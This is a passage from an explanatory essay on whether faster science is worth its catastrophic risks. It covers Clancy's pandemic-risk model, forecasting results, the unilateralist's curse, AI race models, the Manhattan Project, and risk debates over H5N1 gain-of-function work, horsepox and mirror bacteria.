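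Clancy also suspects that the experts are pessimistic in general. Participants most worried about AI gave a 0.14% chance that an asteroid, supervolcano or similar natural disaster would kill over a tenth of humanity by 2100, while those least worried about AI gave 0.01%. The risk from AI has little to do with the risk from natural disasters, so one group is probably too pessimistic or the other too optimistic. Clancy finds it easier to believe that pessimists become experts on catastrophe than that overly optimistic people win forecasting tournaments.

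His evidence on track records was thin. In a 2014 study led by Gary Ackerman, biosecurity experts and futurists estimated how likely various groups were to carry out biological attacks between 2013 and 2022. Their middle estimates added up to 2.75 attacks, and one apparently happened.

The tournament itself now provides better evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores forecasts on the 38 questions with known answers. Superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate. Participants who scored well and those who scored badly held similar views about long-term dangers. Predicting no change did at least as well as the typical participant, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not occur.

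Such a test could hardly have settled the disagreement, because both groups' answers imply that extinction from an engineered disease is unlikely within ten years. The implied chance is 0.0016% for the superforecasters and 0.23% for the experts. However, the scores weaken the argument from track records, because the superforecasters showed no overall advantage.

Superforecasters also did worse than experts on AI. An AI system reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual results an average chance of 9.7%, against the experts' 24.6%. Both groups were too optimistic about green hydrogen and capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they did not underestimate technology in general. Participants finished their forecasts a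 month before the release of ChatGPT. If AI makes it easier to engineer a virus, as Clancy expects, people who underestimated AI may have underestimated the risk of pandemics too. But faster AI progress could also speed up defences, so the size and even the direction of the error are uncertain.

### What newer forecasts add

Later surveys ask directly about AI and disease. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled forecasters. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%, or 1.5% if language models gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. By 2025, leading models were outscoring expert virologists on questions of this kind.

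The beginners in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial showed that answering questions is easier than doing the work. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people before the trial's results were known and 65 of them again afterwards. The median respondent had expected 27% of the beginners with language models to succeed, but only 5% did. Virologists were furthest off, with a median guess of 40%, and superforecasters were closest, with 16%. This is some support for trusting superforecasters, although the groups were small and the differences were not statistically significant.

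The result only slightly lowered the respondents' median forecast of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, accidental or deliberate, from 0.3% to 0.2%. When Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine a later trial in which language models raised the success rate from 5% to 25%, the median rose to 0.7%. The respondents also disagreed widely. In the first survey, a quarter of them put the chance at 0.005% or less, and another quarter at 1% or more.

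None of these figures can replace d in Clancy's model. An epidemic that kills 1% of humanity kills about 800 times as many people as one that kills 100,000. A 0.3% yearly chance of exactly 100,000 deaths would add only about 0.000004 percentage points to each person's yearly chance of dying. It matters more how often an outbreak would go on to kill hundreds of millions.

If AI multiplied Clancy's values of d by five, as it did the median expert's forecast, the experts' d would rise to 0.19%, above the break-even point even without counting the later future. The superforecasters' d would rise to about 0.01%, still far below that point. But if the increase came from AI companies, pausing academic science might not prevent it.

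### If a pause comes too late

In one of his checks, Clancy considers the possibility that scientists have already published everything an attacker needs, and that only better AI is required to make it usable. A pause in science would then reduce people's income and health without delaying the danger. On the experts' forecast, the simpler health model finds that a dollar of science does 227 times as much good as the cash gift if the danger begins now and a pause can still delay it, and 305 times as much if a pause can no longer delay it. Extinction risk doesn't count against science in the second case, because the risk is the same with or without the pause.

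This is reassuring only about the value of general science funding, since the danger would remain. It also assumes the danger arrives all at once. Even if attackers could already learn from published papers how to make one dangerous virus, a later discovery might make the work much cheaper or the virus much deadlier, and delaying that discovery would still help.

A second check assumes that reforms make science better as well as faster. Large organisations such as governments usually get new technology before small groups can afford it. If technology grows by a fraction g each year and defenders get it T years before attackers, defenders have (1 + g)^T times as much technology as attackers. With a ten-year lead, raising growth from 2% to 3% a year increases this ratio from 1.22 to 1.34. Better-run research agencies might also respond more quickly to a new disease. AI could offset some of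 these benefits by giving small groups the same tools sooner.

To reduce extinction risk overall, such reforms would have to make up for the extra year of danger they cause. With a 2% chance each year that present conditions end, the dangerous period lasts about 50 years on average. One more year adds about 2% to the total risk, so the reforms must cut each year's risk by about 2%. Clancy estimates that a year of better science would cut it by only 0.26%, the same proportion by which a year of science lengthens life. Including this benefit raises the break-even values of V by about 17%, from 95 years to 111 in the most pessimistic case.

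The result depends on how long the dangerous period lasts. Clancy assumed a 2% yearly chance that present conditions end, partly because that makes the case for science harder to prove. He calculates that the superforecasters' answers imply a chance of only about 0.05%. The dangerous period would then last some 2,000 years on average, and a lasting 0.26% cut in risk would easily outweigh one extra year of danger. The experts' answers imply a yearly chance of about 0.5%, so the cut would still be too small to outweigh the extra year.

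Science may also end the dangerous period. After adjusting for the chance that AI transforms the world first, Clancy finds that the experts expected the yearly risk of an engineered pandemic to fall from 0.41% in 2030–2050 to 0.13% later in the century. The superforecasters expected a much smaller fall, from 0.06% to 0.05%. If research causes the fall, faster research would make the dangerous period both begin and end sooner. Nobody knows how much of the expected fall the participants attributed to research.

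### Clancy's conclusion

Clancy combines these possibilities into a rough probability that faster science is not worth the risk of extinction. He gives the experts a 25% chance of being right. If they are, he sees a 50% chance that science can still affect when the danger begins and, if it can, a 50% chance that faster science does not bring the world to safety sooner. Multiplying the three gives about 6%, so he thinks it more than 90% likely that faster science is good for people.

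Clancy acknowledges that even a 6% chance of being wrong could outweigh a 94% chance of being right, because the possible loss is so large. He declines to work out the balance because he distrusts models that extend so far beyond historical experience, but his figures allow a rough estimate. In the realistic health model, a year of science is worth about 0.028 years of present world welfare, averaged over the two forecasts. The expected loss is roughly 0.0625 × 0.000229 × V, where V is the value of the future in years of present world welfare. The two are equal when V is about 2,000 years, so someone who values the future more than that would still prefer a pause. This estimate leaves out any extinction risk that faster science would remove by making the world safe sooner. Clancy thinks that outcome is just as likely, and it could cancel the loss entirely.

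He advises pursuing faster science and lower risk as separate goals, with more effort going to speed. He compares this to climate policy, where a government can encourage economic growth and subsidise renewable energy at the same time. He thinks a funder of general science can usually ignore the effect on biological catastrophes, except in unusually risky fields.

### Weak points in the estimate

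The experts' pandemic forecasts come from only 14 biosecurity specialists. The figures that matter most are the chances of extinction from an engineered disease by 2100, which the median expert put at 1% and the median superforecaster at 0.01%. People have little practice telling such small probabilities apart. Before the tournament, the superforecasters' median was 0.1%, ten times higher. Using that figure would lower the break-even value of the future in the realistic health model from 19,000 years to about 1,900.

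Clancy counts the benefits of all science but only the biological dangers, leaving out AI, nuclear weapons and nanotechnology. To the extent that a year of academic science brings those other dangers closer, his estimate is too favourable to science. He also assumes that the pause changes neither when the present era ends nor what follows it, unless an engineered disease ends civilisation first. But a world that paused biology while AI continued might enter the next era with better defences.

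Finally, Clancy uses average science to represent the additional research that a grant pays for. He argues that a one-year pause comes fairly close to measuring the value of that research, because scientists have more good ideas than they can pursue and would turn to the neglected ones. A single field can differ much more from average science. If one field produced 1% of the benefits of science and all of the danger from engineered viruses, the break-even d in the parent's choice would fall from 0.193% to about 0.0019% for pausing that field alone. The superforecasters' 0.0021% and the experts' 0.0385% are both above that.

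## Why well-meaning researchers do dangerous work

Even if pausing all of science would do more harm than good, pausing one dangerous field might not. The researchers in that field could also choose to stop, and nearly all of them want humanity to survive. But well-meaning scientists have often gone ahead with work that their colleagues thought too dangerous. One reason is that when many careful people can each act alone, the group takes risks that most of its members would refuse. Career pressures and competition also encourage researchers to go ahead.

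### The most optimistic person decides

Suppose several laboratories could each carry out the same experiment, and each wants only what is best for the world. Each estimates the experiment's net benefit, and some estimates are too high while others are too low. Only one laboratory has to go ahead for the experiment to happen, so the one with the highest estimate decides for everyone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) calls this problem the "unilateralist's curse" and compares it to the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the bidder who most overestimates an item's value wins it and pays too much.

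In their model, an act has a true value, which is negative if the act does more harm than good. Each person's estimate is the true value plus a random error. If each person has a probability p of wrongly thinking a harmful act is good, the chance that at least one of N people makes this mistake is 1 − (1 − p)^N, the same formula as for people who might misuse a weapon.

Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so that about two-thirds of them fall between −1 and +1. A person acts only if their estimate is positive, which requires an error above +1. The chance of that is 16%. With five people, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − 0.84⁵, or 58%, and with twenty it is 97%. The table shows the chances for other true values.

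| True value of the act | One person | Five people | Twenty people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −0.5 | 31% | 84% | over 99.9% |
| −1 | 16% | 58% | 97% |
| −2 | 2% | 11% | 37% |
| −3 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 3% |

The curse is worst when the harm is small compared with people's uncertainty about it. Even twenty people will probably all refrain from an act that is clearly terrible. But an act that could kill millions may still belong near the top of the table if experts disagree widely about whether it would.

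The calculation also assumes that people make mistakes independently. If all twenty relied on the same faulty textbook, they would be no more likely to act than one person. Scientists in a field share much of their training, so twenty laboratories may make only a handful of independent judgements.

Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, a landowner who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859 because he wanted something to hunt. Many others could have done so earlier but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. Another example is the American magazine *The Progressive*, which worked out and published how the hydrogen bomb works in the late 1970s. Four governments are thought to have known the secret, and each had kept it. The magazine's staff believed that secrecy was fuelling the Cold War, and Bostrom and colleagues think it may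 be too soon to say whether the staff were wrong.

### Ways to hold back

Bostrom and colleagues propose that when several people could each act alone for the common good, each should become less willing to do so, by just enough to cancel the bias toward acting. They call this the "principle of conformity" and suggest several ways to follow it.

The simplest remedy is for researchers to share their evidence and discuss it. But they may still disagree afterwards, and if they are deciding whether to publish a dangerous result, sharing the evidence may itself cause the harm.

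People who can't talk to each other can require a higher estimate of a project's value before they act. If harmful and beneficial projects are equally common, and the errors in the estimates vary as much as the projects' values, two people should act only on estimates above 0.54, and four only on estimates above 1. If four people followed this rule, at least one would carry out a project worth −1 about 9% of the time, compared with 50% if they acted on any positive estimate. At least one would still carry out a project worth +1 about 94% of the time.

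People can also keep their own opinions but let the group decide. A majority vote among five people would approve the project worth −1 only 3% of the time. Even letting the tallest person decide would reduce the chance of approval from 58% to 16%, because the chance would no longer grow with the number of people. Those who cannot hold a vote can imagine one and follow the likely result.

Scientists have sometimes agreed to pause risky research. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The pause lasted until a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, where scientists agreed on guidelines for the work. National rules help less when the research could be done in several countries, because the most permissive country then determines whether it goes ahead.

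### Would sensible people hold back anyway?

The calculation assumes that people act on their first impressions. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, an online essay based on research about juries, argues that rational altruists would not. A scientist's decision to publish a risky paper makes a difference only if nobody else would publish it, so she should consider why the others would hold back. If they would do so because they think the paper is harmful, and their judgment is as good as hers, she has probably missed something.

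Suppose three scientists are each right 75% of the time, and harmful and beneficial papers are equally common. If one of them thinks a paper is beneficial, the odds are 3 to 1 in its favour. Each colleague who disagrees divides those odds by three. If both disagree, the odds fall to 1 to 3, so the paper has a 25% chance of being beneficial.

But if everyone reasoned this way, they would all stay silent whatever they thought of the paper. She could then learn nothing from their silence, so she would be right to publish. The stable outcome is for people who think the paper is beneficial to publish it only some of the time. In a group of fifteen, each person who thought so would publish about 15% of the time.

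| How fifteen scientists decide | A harmful paper appears | A beneficial paper does not appear |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each follows their own impression | 99% | Almost never |
| Each allows for the others' silence | 43% | 18% |
| They hold a majority vote | 2% | 2% |

The 43% barely changes as the group grows, so adding people no longer raises the risk much. But 43% is still well above the 25% chance that a scientist working alone would publish a harmful paper.

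This reply works only if the scientists share the same values, know roughly how many others could publish and how good their judgement is, and trust them to reason in the same way. The others must also have considered the paper, because their silence isn't evidence of anything if they never had the idea. This is most likely with a completely new discovery.

The essay cites evidence that people can reason like this. Individual jurors took account of what their vote would mean if it were decisive, and companies in US federal auctions largely avoided the winner's curse. However, a company that overpays can bid more carefully next time, whereas nobody can learn to avoid existential catastrophes by trial and error.

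### Vetoes and mavericks

Giving everyone a veto would stop most harmful projects but would also block good ones. If a project is worth +1 and any of five people can block it, there is a 58% chance that someone will, and with twenty people the chance is 97%. Bostrom and colleagues regard this as the same curse in reverse, and mention the vetoes of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council.

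This objection is strongest when a veto is final and blocking a good project does as much harm as allowing a bad one, but often neither is true. A review board can approve an experiment next year that it refused this year, but nobody can take back a published method. People might reasonably give up many useful projects to avoid one that could end civilisation. They would need a better reason to give up most vaccine research, so a majority vote is usually preferable to giving each of twenty people a veto.

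A different objection is that science owes much to people who ignored the majority. In an earlier draft of *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) admit that their principle seems to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church, an implication they call embarrassing. They suggest that people may remember the mavericks who succeeded and forget those who did harm. Humanity may also have been lucky, since the separate gambles amounted to one large bet that science would turn out well.

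Another of their explanations is that scholars used to be far too deferential, so the curse pushed them closer to the right amount of independence. If that pressure to conform still exists, removing the curse alone could make things worse. They suspect the pressure has weakened, because scientists now win prizes for originality.

The historical objection also depends on future mistakes being no worse than past ones. Astronomers could have corrected Galileo if he had been wrong, but if a scientist is wrong about a deadly virus, there may be no one left to correct the mistake. The record of past mavericks is therefore a good reason not to interfere with most science, but a poor guide to the few experiments whose results could be irreversible.

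Conformity can also protect the powerful, because the result of a vote depends heavily on who takes part. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, and most officials with access to them would probably have voted against the leak. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that a wider vote that included the public might have supported it.

### Who enters a field, and who gets the credit

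The people able to carry out a dangerous project are often those who already thought it was a good idea. Bostrom and colleagues point out that anyone who thought otherwise may never have learned the necessary skills. Suppose a hundred students consider entering a field whose true value is −1, and their estimates of that value have the same errors as before. About sixteen think the field worthwhile and join. Their average estimate is about +0.5, and all of them would vote in favor of the work.

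If the field were really worth +1, about 84 would join, and they would be unanimous too. Agreement inside the field is therefore weak evidence that the field is safe. The number of capable people who stayed away would be more informative, but nobody counts them.

Real students also choose a field because it is interesting or well paid, and some join because they are worried about it and want to make it safer. Insiders also learn things that outsiders do not know. These factors weaken the effect of self-selection but do not remove it. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an advocacy essay against building superhuman AI, claims that self-selection shaped the leading AI companies, because people who thought such systems would be hard to control did not found them.

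Scientists' careers depend on being first. A scientist who delays a discovery to consult others may lose the credit to someone less careful, and the result becomes public anyway. Credit also helps win the next grant. Suppose five scientists could each carry out a project worth −1, and being first is worth 0.5 to each of them on the same scale. They will then go ahead even if they think the project slightly harmful, and the chance that at least one of them carries it out rises from 58% to 84%. Ambition has the same effect if it makes unselfish scientists overestimate the project's value by 0.5.

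### What a race does to caution

Teams that compete for a powerful technology have a further reason to take risks. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build AI, though the model also applies to other technologies. Each team has a random capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so safety slows a team down. The winner causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

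A team's "enmity" towards its rivals determines how much it minds losing, from 0, where it does not care who succeeds, to 1, where it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Each team chooses the level of safety that serves it best, given what the others do.

The table uses the paper's formulas with an enmity of 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2. A team that abandons all safety therefore gains as much as it would by raising its capability by half the full range.

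| What teams know about capability | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing, even about their own | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous. A team's carelessness causes a disaster only if that team wins, and each team is less likely to win against more competitors, so it has less reason to be careful. But more teams can make the race safer when each team knows only its own capability, because the weak teams then take the most risks and are less likely to win against more competitors. For example, if enmity is 0.5 and capabilities range up to 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk of disaster from 3% to 1.3%.

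Better information also increases the danger in this example. A team that learns it is weak may cut corners to make up for it, and a leader that learns a rival is close behind may do the same. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) show in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* that the leader's response depends on small leads being decisive. When luck plays a large part in who wins, a race between two countries is safer if both know each other's capability than if each knows only its own.

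Reducing enmity lowers the risk in every version of Armstrong and colleagues' model. With five teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, halving enmity cuts the risk from 60% to 20%. The model leaves out safety work that also improves performance, so it may overstate the conflict between caution and speed.

### "If we don't, someone worse will"

People in a race often justify taking part by saying that a more dangerous rival would otherwise win. This can be true, but it depends on several conditions. Suppose a rival would develop the technology with probability q, and would then cause a catastrophe with probability R. If a more careful team stays out, the risk is

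q × R

If the careful team enters, it finishes first with probability w and causes a catastrophe with probability S. If it doesn't finish first, the rival may still succeed. The risk becomes

w × S + (1 − w) × q × R

Entering lowers the risk only if S is less than q × R, so a team half as dangerous as its rival should enter only if the rival is more likely than not to succeed.

That rule assumes the rival behaves the same whether or not the careful team enters. In practice, the rival may work harder or take less care. The table gives examples in which the careful team has a 50% chance of finishing first. Unless the table lists other values, R is 20% and S is 10%.

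| Situation | Risk if the careful team stays out | Risk if it enters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The rival is certain to succeed | 20% | 15% |
| The rival has a 60% chance | 12% | 11% |
| The rival has a 40% chance | 8% | 9% |
| The rival has a 60% chance, which competition raises to 90% | 12% | 14% |
| The rival is certain to succeed, but competition raises R to 30% and S to 18% | 20% | 24% |

The last row shows that being certain of a rival is not enough to justify entering. Competition can also bring the technology forward by several years, leaving less time to prepare defences. The formula holds only if whoever finishes first stops the other from finishing. If the rival builds the technology anyway, the world faces both dangers.

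The people who estimate these figures usually want to do the work. Several teams can each believe they are the careful one, and the team that most overestimates its own caution, or its rival's progress, is the most likely to start. Some people use a weaker version of the argument, as Elon Musk did when he explained his decision to develop AI by saying it was happening whether he took part or not. But one more competitor can make a race more dangerous even if the race would have happened anyway.

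### The Manhattan Project

This argument was unusually strong for the scientists who built the atomic bomb. Szilard first tried to prevent a race by keeping his idea of a nuclear chain reaction secret. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) reports that secrecy became much harder after the German chemist Otto Hahn discovered in December 1938 that uranium atoms could split. Hahn published almost immediately, although the Nazi regime worried him.

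Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer realised within about a week of one another that a chain reaction might be possible. Szilard asked Fermi and Joliot-Curie to keep quiet. Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published anyway, reporting in April 1939 that splitting uranium released enough neutrons for a chain reaction. A week later German officials held a secret meeting on the subject, and their war office started a nuclear project. Szilard's plan failed because it needed everyone to cooperate and one team refused.

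Szilard then argued for an American bomb. He and Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt in August 1939 because they feared that Hitler might get one first. In Britain, the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat had also decided to tell nobody about the chain reaction. He changed his mind when war broke out, and Bostrom et al. credit him with setting off the British project by confiding in colleagues. Rotblat wanted the bomb only to deter Hitler from using one.

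Germany turned out to be much less likely to build a bomb than the Allied scientists feared. In June 1942 Hitler decided against a major effort because his advisers expected a bomb to take three or four years. The Allied scientists did not know this, and the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (2022) concludes that they were right to press ahead in 1942 on the evidence they had. Einstein said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail.

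The scientists' good intentions also did not determine how the bomb was used. American political and military leaders controlled it and dropped it on two Japanese cities, though few people would have preferred Hitler to have it. Soviet spies stole the project's secrets, which helped the Soviet Union build a bomb sooner. *Reflections on making the atomic bomb*, an online essay, guesses that without the project the bomb would have arrived several years later, probably in several countries at once. It is hard to say whether that would have been safer.

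American experts misjudged a rival again in the late 1950s, when they believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles and called for a rapid build-up. By 1961 intelligence showed that the Soviets had four such missiles and the United States about forty. But such fears are sometimes correct. The Soviet Union tested a hydrogen bomb in 1953, only a year after the United States.

Rotblat had doubts well before the war ended. He saw how much effort the bomb required, but he stayed because the Germans might find a shortcut. *Leaving the bomb project* (Rotblat, 1985) describes working on the bomb as traumatic. When Rotblat learned in late 1944 that Germany had abandoned its project, he resigned. Holdren's *Retrospective* says Rotblat was the only scientist to leave on moral grounds.

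Germany's surrender in May 1945 removed the original reason for the project, but the others kept working until they tested the bomb in July. Rotblat recalled that many were curious to see whether their calculations were right. Some hoped to shorten the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. Each scientist could also tell himself that the work would continue without him. Szilard stayed too, but organised a petition against using the bomb on Japan without first giving it a chance to surrender.

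Rotblat's departure might have prompted some of his colleagues to reconsider. But security officers had accused him of spying, and the authorities forbade him to tell the others why he was leaving.

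## Dangerous research done for protection in virology, synthetic biology and AI

The atomic scientists built the atomic bomb because they feared that someone worse would build it first. Some virologists have made viruses more dangerous to prepare for natural pandemics, and the founders of several AI companies are building systems that they think could end civilisation. Only a few laboratories do the most dangerous work in each field, so governments could in principle watch them closely.

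### Making bird flu spread through the air

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that rarely infects people and does not spread easily between them, but it has killed about 60% of those known to have caught it. In 2011 two teams of virologists announced that they had made versions that could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists often use to study how flu spreads among people. Ron Fouchier led one team at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the universities of Wisconsin and Tokyo. According to *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments*, both teams worked under the same NIH grant.

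People often call such experiments "gain-of-function" research because they give an organism a new ability. The term also covers much harmless work, so Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, criticize only research that aims to create microbes likely to be both deadly and contagious in people.

Supporters said the experiments settled whether H5N1 could become contagious among mammals, which some flu experts had doubted. The results also gave health officials a list of mutations to look for in wild viruses, so they could prepare vaccines before a pandemic began.

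Lipsitch and Inglesby doubt that the list makes anyone safer, because the effect of a mutation depends on the rest of the virus's genes. In 2009 scientists worried when a mutation known for making flu deadlier and more contagious turned up in some samples of that year's pandemic strain, but it did neither in that strain. Nobody has identified a pandemic flu strain before the pandemic started. Some countries were already stockpiling H5N1 vaccine before the experiments, and Lipsitch and Inglesby saw no change in policy afterwards. Supporters can reply that research often has unexpected benefits, but safer flu research paid for with the same money could have them too.

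### Two estimates of the chance of an escape

Lipsitch and Inglesby multiplied the chance that someone in a laboratory catches the virus by the chance that the infection then spreads worldwide. US laboratories working with dangerous pathogens had reported four infections at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment, in 2,044 laboratory-years. That is about 0.2% a year for each laboratory. Modelled estimates of the chance of global spread after one such infection range from 5% to 60%.

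0.002 × 0.05 = 0.0001

0.002 × 0.6 = 0.0012

Each laboratory would therefore have roughly a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of starting a pandemic each year. Past flu pandemics infected between 24% and 38% of humanity, and Lipsitch and Inglesby assume the new virus would kill between 1% and 60% of the people it infected. In a world of 7 billion, that would mean between 17 million and 1.6 billion deaths. (The paper gives 2 million and 1.4 billion, but its inputs produce these higher figures.) They conclude that a year of such work in one laboratory would kill between 2,000 and 1.4 million people on average.

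A second set of records, from laboratories run by the NIH's institute for infectious diseases, implies a higher risk. Workers there had three accidental infections in 634,500 hours, or about one for every hundred years of full-time work. At that rate, each full-time worker would have a 0.05% to 0.6% chance of starting a pandemic each year.

Fouchier (2015), in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, recalculated the risk for his own laboratory, taking its safeguards into account.

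| Step in the calculation | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yearly chance that a worker is infected | 1 in 100 | Less than 1 in 70,000 |
| Sealed cabinets, training and working in pairs | No adjustment | Divides the risk by 10 |
| Vaccinating the workers | No adjustment | Cuts the risk by 65% |
| Antiviral drugs after an exposure | No adjustment | Cut the risk by 80% |
| Chance that one infection spreads widely | 5% to 60% | 5% to 60%, before the next three steps |
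| Treated workers give off less virus | No adjustment | Divides the risk by 100 |
| Quarantine | No adjustment | Divides the risk by 100 |
| The virus spreads less well than pandemic flu | No adjustment | Divides the risk by 2 |
| Yearly chance of an escape, per worker | 0.05% to 0.6% | At most 1 in 300 billion |

Fouchier estimates that, in a laboratory with ten workers, an infection would spread to other people less than once in 33 billion years, and he calls the risk negligible. His risk estimate is about 2 billion times lower than the highest estimate in the other column.

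Some of the difference comes from the infection rate each side starts with. None of the infections in the US records involved a virus, so Fouchier counts fewer than one infection. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015) point out in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”* that a record without accidents still allows for a substantial risk. As a rule of thumb, if something has not happened in n years, its yearly chance could be as high as 3 ÷ n. Here that is 3 ÷ 2,044, or about 0.15% per laboratory per year, which is close to the 0.2% that Fouchier rejects.

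They also call his factor of 10 for better containment arbitrary, and Fouchier himself says nobody has measured it. The adjustments for vaccines and drugs partly count the same protection twice, because many workers in the accident records had already received them. Clinical studies suggest vaccines and drugs together would make an infected worker five to eight times less infectious, far less than a hundred times. Quarantine helps only if somebody notices the infection in time.

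Accidents can also bypass all these safeguards at once. In three incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), workers sent dangerous material out of a high-containment laboratory because they thought it was harmless. The sender's sealed cabinets and vaccinated staff could not protect the laboratory that received it. If there is only a 1% chance that Fouchier's safeguards all fail together in this way, and the risk in that case is 0.01% a year, the lowest of Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimates, the overall risk would be one in a million a year. That is about 33,000 times Fouchier's figure.

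Lipsitch and Inglesby's range is rough too. They acknowledge that most of this research takes place in laboratories safer than the average in their records, and that a virus able to spread between ferrets may not spread between people. Fouchier adds that none of the ferrets that caught his virus through the air died of it.

But if results in ferrets are a poor guide to effects in people, the list of warning mutations loses much of its value. Suppose a quarter of the viruses made in such experiments would be dangerous to humans and the rest mild. The risk would fall to a quarter of the original estimate, a level Lipsitch and Inglesby still consider far too high. Three out of four warnings based on the mutations would be false alarms, and health officials would not know which. Lipsitch and Inglesby also recall that Fouchier had earlier described his creation as "probably one of the most dangerous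 viruses you can make".

Fouchier works in the field and holds a related patent, as he declares in his article. Lipsitch and Inglesby wanted people with no stake in the result to do the assessment. The NIH hired a consulting firm, Gryphon Scientific, for this during a funding moratorium that began in 2014. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* reports the firm's conclusion that laboratory accidents in the United States had a 0.002% to 0.1% chance of causing a pandemic each year. Including deliberate misuse and research in other countries raises this to between 0.016% and 0.8%. Even Gryphon's specialists lacked good data. Ritterson and Casagrande (2017), in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed To Reduce Risk*, called for more research on how laboratory accidents happen.

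None of these figures is the chance of an existential catastrophe. If one such pandemic in 10,000 ended humanity (a guess), the yearly chance of extinction from such pandemics would be between 1 in 62 million and 1 in 1.25 million. The higher figure is a large risk for one small field, because it is close to the 1-in-870,000 limit on the risk from all natural causes together, which is inferred from how long the genus *Homo* has survived.

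### Fourteen laboratories among thousands

As of 2017, 14 laboratories were working on bird flu viruses altered to spread through the air between mammals, according to *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections*. By Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimates, these laboratories together would have a 0.14% to 1.4% chance of starting a pandemic each year, and up to a 13% chance within a decade. Fouchier observes that natural flu pandemics have occurred about every 30 years, which is roughly a 3% chance a year. The laboratories would increase that risk slightly at the low estimate and by nearly half at the high one, and a virus that escaped from them might be far deadlier.

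By comparison, the world has several thousand biosafety level 3 laboratories, and the United States alone had 1,362 in 2008, according to *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* (Merler, Ajelli and colleagues, 2013). Well under 1% of them therefore held the altered bird flu viruses. A government could stop the work without disrupting most research on infectious disease, and it would know which laboratories to inspect. When the United States stopped new funding in 2014, officials found only about 18 NIH projects that might be affected.

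The small number of laboratories helps less after they publish, because better containment does not stop someone elsewhere from misusing the results.

### Horsepox and the search for new viruses

In 2018 a Canadian team led by the virologist David Evans reported that it had recreated horsepox, a virus thought to be extinct. A company that hoped to turn the virus into a safer smallpox vaccine funded the work. Horsepox is not known to threaten people, but it is closely related to smallpox, which was eradicated by 1980 and is officially kept in only two laboratories. Critics objected that the paper could help someone recreate smallpox, and that safer vaccines were already available or well advanced. Evans thought that specialists already knew smallpox could be recreated, and that governments needed to take the possibility seriously.

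The US Agency for International Development took a similar risk with DEEP VZN, a programme it launched in 2021 with a planned budget of $125 million. Its scientists would have collected thousands of unknown viruses from wild animals and worked out which were most likely to cause a pandemic. The biologist Kevin Esvelt argued that the most dangerous of them might never have infected a human on their own, but that once their genomes were public, anyone able to make a virus would know which ones to make. The list would have protected people only if someone developed vaccines or drugs against those viruses, and companies have little reason to spend money on a disease nobody has caught. The agency cancelled the programme in 2023.

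### Mirror life

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* against creating mirror bacteria, which some of them had been working towards. Many of life's molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, and all known organisms use the same form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Biologists had wanted to build one out of curiosity and because mirror-image molecules might make long-lasting drugs. But the immune defences of people, animals and plants recognise germs partly by the shape of their molecules, and might fail to detect a mirror bacterium. The viruses that normally limit bacterial populations could not infect it. The scientists feared that it could spread through the environment and kill a large share of living species.

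Kate Adamala, one of the biologists working towards a mirror cell, gave up the work, and Nielsen (2025) notes in *ASI existential risk* that others in the group did too. This is unusually strong evidence of danger, because they had chosen the field and changed their minds after looking more closely.

The decision was also easier than it would have been for the flu researchers. The 38 scientists thought a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away, so nobody had to destroy a finished result or give up a working product. Only a few groups had the skills to make progress towards one. Chemists can make mirror-image drugs without creating anything alive, so most of the medical benefit would still be available under a ban.

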